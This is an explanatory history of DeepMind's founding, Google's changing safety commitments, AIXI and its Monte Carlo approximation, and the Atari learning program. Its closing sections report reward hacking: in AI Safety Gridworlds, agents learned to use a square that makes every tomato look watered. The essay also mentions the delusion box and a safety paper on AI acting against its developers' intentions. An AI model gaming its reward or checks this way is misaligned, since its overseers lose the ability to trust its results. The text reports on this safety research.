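| 2018 | Google adopts principles that exclude weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Hassabis signs a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google takes over DeepMind's health division. |
| 2021 | Google ends several years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. |
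| 2025 | Google removes the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its principles. |
| 2026 | Google signs a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. |

DeepMind's health division was an early test of whether the company's promises could be relied on. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patients' data with Google's accounts, products or services. Two years later DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice that the division would move to Google. DeepMind told Hodson that the contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google still could not use the data for its other products. Critics nevertheless considered the promise broken, because the separation between the companies had made it convincing.

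Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the Pentagon contract. More than 250 of his colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also wrote to Hassabis, who referred his proposal for a review body to two policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner then resigned. Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argued that this contradicted the post Hassabis had co-written, which announced the removal of the weapons exclusion.

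Turner is right that the published principles changed. Whether Google also broke the terms of the 2014 sale is less clear, at least legally, because those terms covered DeepMind's technology and the models have come from a merged laboratory since 2023. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* nevertheless concludes that Google has broken the promises it made when it bought the company. That conclusion is fair if Google is judged by what the founders thought they had secured.

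Hassabis had by then stopped relying on formal guarantees. He said he had decided to put the energy that went into "the trustless negotiation" into creating real trust, and that "safety isn't about governance structures". This approach made the safeguards depend on the people in charge, and two of the three founders have since left their positions. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Legg stayed, and in 2023 Hassabis's *Announcing Google DeepMind* named him as one of five people who would choose the merged laboratory's scientific board. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive during a restructuring. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delayed models and several prominent departures. Hassabis became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a role that *Google-parent Alphabet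 shakes up AI division* (eNCA, 2026) describes as more focused on long-term strategy.

### Did the institute make AI safer, or faster?

In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute's most important contribution, "by far", was to point out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place, since the AI developers he met were not necessarily aware of it. By that standard the institute succeeded with DeepMind. One of the company's founders had spent years on the institute's mailing lists and blogs, and the company demanded safety terms from Google long before most of the industry discussed safety.

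The institute was only partly responsible for DeepMind's attitude to risk. Its influence came largely through Legg, who was worried about superintelligence before he met Hassabis and had rejected the institute's method. Suleyman's interest in oversight came more from his work in public policy. Yudkowsky credits Hassabis with a better grasp of the danger than many people have, "though unfortunately not on quite the same page". A former MIRI researcher recalled Yudkowsky saying that it was naive to expect DeepMind to stop dangerous research. Yudkowsky did not remember saying so, but thought he might have said that it was unclear whether Hassabis had the power to stop Google's chief executive from turning up an AGI.

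Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued the opposite in February 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, and he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. But Altman is a good witness on the decision to start OpenAI, and Mallaby's account supports the claim about DeepMind's funding.

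The founders met Thiel through the institute's conference. Musk was part of Thiel's circle, and his boasting attracted Google. Google's purchase then alarmed Musk, who helped to found OpenAI so that Google would not control AGI alone. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. A few months later Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime".

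Dario Amodei had raised the possibility of such an outcome when he joined the 2011 call between Karnofsky and Tallinn, a decade before he co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones "most likely to set off the bomb". He was not talking about DeepMind and had no particular mechanism in mind, but his worry fits what happened, because people who wanted to make AGI safe kept founding companies to build it.

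Yudkowsky puts the turning point later than Altman does. In 2021 he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, and he blamed Musk. By this account the harm came after DeepMind's founding, so the introduction to Thiel was not to blame, though the institute's wider influence still would be if Altman is right about why OpenAI began. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book also thinks Altman and Musk triggered the race, and is not convinced by Mallaby's tendency to see it as inevitable.

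How much the introduction sped up AI depends on what would have happened without it. In August 2010 very few investors would have funded an AGI company. By the end of 2012 Thiel considered the field too mainstream, and the neural network that changed people's minds had come from Toronto, not from DeepMind or anyone in the institute's circle. A founder who failed to raise money in 2010 could have tried again about two years later with a much better chance. On that reasoning, the institute's help brought DeepMind's start forward by a couple of years at most, and the whole field by less.

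The effect on who took part was probably larger. Without DeepMind, Google might have bought a laboratory whose founders had no interest in AGI, and Musk would have had less reason to start a competitor. The introduction put people worried about safety in charge of a leading laboratory, but it also gave other worried people a reason to compete with them. Both judgements can be right, since one concerns the founders' intentions and the other their rivals' reactions.

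Hassabis can no longer rely on a singleton. In a 2026 essay he proposed an American standards body to which the leading laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Soares, of MIRI, welcomed Hassabis's admission that the race was "extremely intense", but was disappointed that the proposal included tests for whether models were dangerous and no plan for what to do if they were.

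## What moved from Hutter's group to DeepMind

Legg brought DeepMind a theory of intelligence and useful contacts. Universal AI helped define DeepMind's goal, and some of the company's staff came from that field. Several researchers Legg had known in Switzerland later joined him at DeepMind. In 2013 the company announced a program that learned to play Atari games by maximising reward, but nearly all the methods behind it came from outside universal AI.

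### Who joined, and when

Four of the researchers Legg thanks in his thesis later worked at DeepMind: Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul, Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau. Only Orseau became known for work on Hutter's theory. The other three wrote their doctorates under Schmidhuber, whose laboratory was best known for neural networks. Hutter had worked in that laboratory too, so people easily confuse his students with Schmidhuber's.

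| Researcher | Connection | At DeepMind by |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Hutter's doctoral student | 2010, as co-founder |
| Daan Wierstra | Schmidhuber's doctoral student | 2013 |
| Alex Graves | Schmidhuber's doctoral student | 2013 |
| David Silver | Hutter's co-author and Hassabis's friend | 2013 |
| Joel Veness | Co-author of both Hutter and Legg | 2015 |
| Tom Schaul | Schmidhuber's doctoral student | 2015 |
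| Laurent Orseau | Co-author of the delusion box paper | 2016 |
| Jan Leike | Hutter's doctoral student | 2017 |
| Tom Everitt | Hutter's doctoral student | 2017 |
| Marcus Hutter | Author of the theory | 2020 |

The years come from publications or interviews that show each person was at the company by then, so some may have joined earlier. Apart from Legg and Silver, the specialists in universal AI appear only after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Silver had written about AIXI with Hutter, but he had known Hassabis since Cambridge and would probably have joined even without the link to Hutter.

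Those who came later were open about their interest in the theory. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists Veness's Google user name as "aixi". The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter* introduces Hutter as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, about ten years after his student helped found the company.

### An AIXI that runs on a workstation

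Veness and Silver helped Hutter answer the complaint that nobody could use AIXI. A first version of their work, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), appeared that September, when Hutter was already in Australia. The fullest account is the journal version, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011). AIXI's formula contains a weighted sum over all programs and a search through all possible futures, and the paper replaces both with approximations that a computer can calculate.

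They replaced the sum over programs with context-tree weighting, a data compression method. It predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and nobody has to specify in advance how many of them matter. For example, one tree might give a 10% chance of a 1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the tree might also use the bit before it, giving a 30% chance of a 1 if that earlier bit was 1 and 50% if it was 0. The method averages over every such tree up to a chosen depth, and trees with fewer branches start with more weight.

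Each tree estimates its probabilities by counting. After *a* zeros and *b* ones in a given context, it sets the chance of another one at

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

Suppose the bits so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the method looks back one bit at most. There are then two possible trees, which start with equal weight. The first ignores the previous bit, and its successive predictions give the last four bits a combined probability of 3/128. The second uses the previous bit. Only ones have followed zeros and only zeros have followed ones, so it gives the same four bits a probability of 9/64. This is six times as high, so the second tree now has six-sevenths of the weight. It gives a 5/6 chance that the next bit is 1, while the first tree gives 1/2. The weighted average is about 79%.

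There are 458,330 different trees of depth five or less, and the number roughly squares with each further level. The method never has to list them. For each context *n* it calculates one probability for all the bits that followed that context:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_n^{\text{count}}+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

The first half treats earlier bits as irrelevant, and the second half splits the data by one more bit of the past. With a depth of five, a new bit changes the values in only six contexts, yet the result is exactly the average over all the trees. Veness and colleagues adapted the method to take the agent's actions into account without predicting them.

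Replacing programs with trees of limited depth keeps AIXI's preference for simple explanations but gives up most of its generality. A tree that looks back 96 bits cannot represent a rule that depends on anything earlier, such as counting to a million, which a short program can do.

The search through all futures was equally impractical. In their Pac-Man task the agent has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so a plan only four cycles long has about 5 × 10²¹ possible courses, even before counting rewards. The agent instead simulated about 500 futures, using its own predictions, and spent more of them on promising actions. At each step of a simulation it picked the action with the highest value of

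$$\text{average reward so far}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

Here *T* is the number of earlier simulations that reached this point, *T*ₐ is the number that then tried action *a*, and *C* controls how much the agent experiments. If *C* is 1, an action that has averaged 0.6 in 90 simulations gets a value of 0.83, and one that has averaged 0.5 in 10 simulations gets 1.18. The agent tries the second action next because it has tried that action fewer times. Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that for planning they "essentially just took the ideas" from programs that played Go in 2006.

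### What the agent learned to play

Veness and colleagues gave the agent eight small problems without telling it the rules. With the amounts of experience shown here, it came close to the best possible score on all of them.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Find and stay near one of four cells, with no useful observations | 5,000 | 0.50 |
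| Cheese maze | Find cheese while sensing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and open the other | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |
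| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an opponent who makes no mistakes | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs wherever the researchers could compare them. But the researchers had set its memory, planning distance and rate of random exploration separately for each task. It needed random exploration because, unlike AIXI, it could not plan far enough ahead to see the value of what it might learn.

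Most of the success came from prediction. When the researchers replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only compared first actions, scores hardly changed on seven of the eight tasks. On the other task, the extended tiger problem, which requires a sequence of preparatory actions, the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent saw only part of the maze. Each cycle it received 16 bits, which indicated adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 when a ghost caught it. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in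 long, empty corridors.

In February 2012 Hutter called the work a practical breakthrough that was "finally muting earlier critique" that universal AI was only a theory. He noted that there were hundreds of other 1980s arcade games, and wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn them all by trial and error. He thought a variant of the Monte Carlo agent could do it.

DeepMind announced something close to this less than two years later, but with a different kind of algorithm. Veness and colleagues had already written that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, because it would need far too much experience to learn the large trees involved.

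### Turning the intelligence measure into a test

Meanwhile, Legg was trying to make the universal intelligence measure practical. He was already at DeepMind when he and Veness, then at the University of Alberta, released a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people who wanted to build generally intelligent machines could not reliably measure progress.

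Nobody can calculate the weights that the measure gives to different environments, but it is easy to sample environments with roughly the right probabilities. If a computer generates programs at random, simple environments come up more often, so the tester only has to average the agent's scores.

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, in which almost any random string is a program. The agent's action went on the program's input tape, and the first two symbols of output served as the reward and the observation. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, to avoid waiting for programs that never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

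They compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order. The Monte Carlo version of AIXI came first, followed by three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, then an agent that only tracked which action brought the best rewards, and finally one that chose at random. One of the Q-learning agents used a rule that Hutter and Legg had devised. In shorter runs, the AIXI agent lost its advantage because its more complex model took longer to learn.

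This is modest support for the measure. Legg and Veness judged the test successful because it ranked the agents as they had expected, so it could hardly have revealed anything surprising about intelligence. The test also depended on the choice of programming language. Hibbard had pointed out in 2009 that a badly chosen universal machine could distort the measure. Legg and Veness accepted this but hoped that a simple, natural machine would work well, and they acknowledged that BF was only one example.

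Veness and three co-authors soon developed an alternative. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari 2600 games into a common test for learning programs. They cited Hutter and Legg for theories of general AI, but wrote that tests based on such theories needed much more work before they could rival a large set of existing games.

Atari games were useful for testing because they were varied, they were interesting enough to challenge people, and their designers had no stake in any AI method. The program took the screen image as input, chose among 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed), and received the change in score as its reward. Bellemare and colleagues recommended adjusting a method on a few games and then testing it on others. In their own trial, they used 5 games for adjustment and 50 for testing, and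 no learning method did well on all of them.

### DeepMind's Atari program

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver, Graves, Wierstra and others, describes a program trained on seven of these games. The program received the last four screen images and the score. A neural network estimated how much reward would eventually follow each joystick action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acted at random.

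The estimates came from Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. If an action *a* in situation *s* brings a reward *r* and leads to situation *s′*, the estimate should move towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network's estimate for a shot is 5. The shot earns a reward of 1 and leads to a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 6. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training raises the estimate for the shot.

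Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often become unstable, partly because successive screens are so similar. Mnih and colleagues stored up to a million recent experiences and trained the network on random samples from this memory, a technique called experience replay. They used the same network design for all seven games and almost exactly the same settings. These were the average scores:

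| Game | Best earlier learner | DeepMind's program | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program beat the expert on three games and did worst relative to people on games where a good strategy took a long time to produce results. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with human-level play on six games, but six is the number of games on which it beat all earlier programs, including one that evolved its strategies.

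A larger version followed in *Nature* in 2015, with Veness, Legg and Hassabis among the authors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the system learned 49 games from pixels and a score, and used a second, temporarily frozen copy of the network to keep the training targets steady. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

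### What it shared with universal AI

The Atari program closely fits the informal definition behind the universal intelligence measure. It had to achieve goals in a range of environments, started without knowing the rules, and received a single number as feedback on how well it was doing.

A network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* points out, but this does not make DeepMind's learning program less general by Legg and Hutter's measure, which also starts the agent afresh in each environment. The agent in their measure corresponds to the learning program, and a trained network is only the state that the program reaches after playing one game. The choice of environments is a more serious difference. People designed all 49 games for other people to enjoy, while the measure covers every environment a computer could generate.

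Inside, the program had little in common with AIXI or its Monte Carlo version.

| | AIXI | Monte Carlo AIXI | Atari program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Which programs could be its environment | Which short-memory trees predict well | How much reward each action will bring |
| How it chooses | Searches all futures | Samples some futures | Takes the highest estimate |
| How it explores | As part of its plan | Partly at random | Partly at random |

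AIXI predicts what its environment will do and plans accordingly. DeepMind's program learned directly which actions brought reward, without predicting or planning. Because the scale of scores varies so much between games, Mnih and colleagues replaced the actual score changes during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. The program therefore could not distinguish small gains from large ones.

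The references in the 2013 paper show where its methods came from. Mnih and his colleagues cite a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, earlier work by co-author Martin Riedmiller on neural networks and Q-learning, and the Toronto network that won the 2012 image recognition contest. Mnih had just completed a doctorate in Toronto. The paper also cites four papers that Veness co-wrote, all from his work in Alberta, and nothing by Hutter or Legg.

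The founders acknowledged the theory in a limited way in the 2015 *Nature* paper. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's article on universal intelligence when it describes a single algorithm with a wide range of abilities as a central goal of general AI, but for the program's methods it refers to neural networks, reinforcement learning and the brain. These citations probably reflect what universal AI contributed, which was a precise way for Legg to state the aim but not a method for building the program.

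The contribution of neuroscience is harder to judge. The *Nature* paper calls experience replay biologically inspired, and Hassabis had told the 2010 Singularity Summit that the brain replays experiences during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had used replay to train neural networks by 1993, and the 2013 paper gives only technical reasons for using it. Hassabis may have thought the technique was worth trying because of neuroscience, but an engineer could have found it in Lin's work.

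Tree search, the planning half of the Monte Carlo agent, became important at DeepMind. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks and beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hutter and his co-authors had borrowed the method from Go programs, so AlphaGo is not evidence that AIXI shaped the company's technology.

### Universal AI at Google DeepMind

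Hutter makes weaker claims for AIXI as a design than he did in 2012. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said the Monte Carlo agent had succeeded on "some small toy problems", and called AIXI "completely useless from a practical point of view". He still values it as a gold standard, and *From AGI to ASI* treats it in much the same way. A researcher deciding how a system should learn or plan can look at what AIXI does and approximate that part.

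Hutter also said that when he entered the field, he disliked neural networks because they relied on rules of thumb. At Google DeepMind he has helped connect them with his theory. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Hutter, Orseau, Veness and their colleagues used the theory to generate training data. They ran random programs, many of them in a variant of the programming language BF, and trained neural networks to predict the output. A network that did this perfectly would behave like Solomonoff's predictor. With Wyeth, Hutter was still working in 2025 on how to make AIXI part of the world it predicts.

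Google DeepMind's definition of AGI keeps the general idea of Legg and Hutter's measure but not the mathematics. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg co-wrote, rates systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, regardless of how they work inside. It replaces the sum over all computable environments with a comparison to people. An "expert" AGI, for instance, performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The comparison is easier to apply and avoids the choice of a universal machine, but it requires someone to choose the tasks.

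The theory has more clearly influenced the company's safety research. In 2017 Leike, Everitt, Orseau, Legg and four colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple computer worlds in which an agent's reward can differ from what its designers want. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. This is a small, runnable version of the delusion box that Orseau described for AIXI-like agents in 2011. The researchers tested two learning programs based on neural networks, and both learned to use the square.

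On the podcast, Hutter gave the more everyday example of a lift. If designers reward it for keeping waiting times short, it may pick everyone up and never let them out. If they also count the time spent inside, it may ignore the people on the top floor. For a household robot, he proposed that people reward it as it works, much as parents train a child. He thought this should work reasonably well while the robot was below human level, but would become critical at that level.

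Legg also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for systems that outperform 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper concentrates on the dangers of people misusing AI and of AI knowingly acting against its developers' intentions. DeepMind assumes that developers will continue to build AI much as they do now, so its plans deal mainly with training, supervising and securing neural networks.
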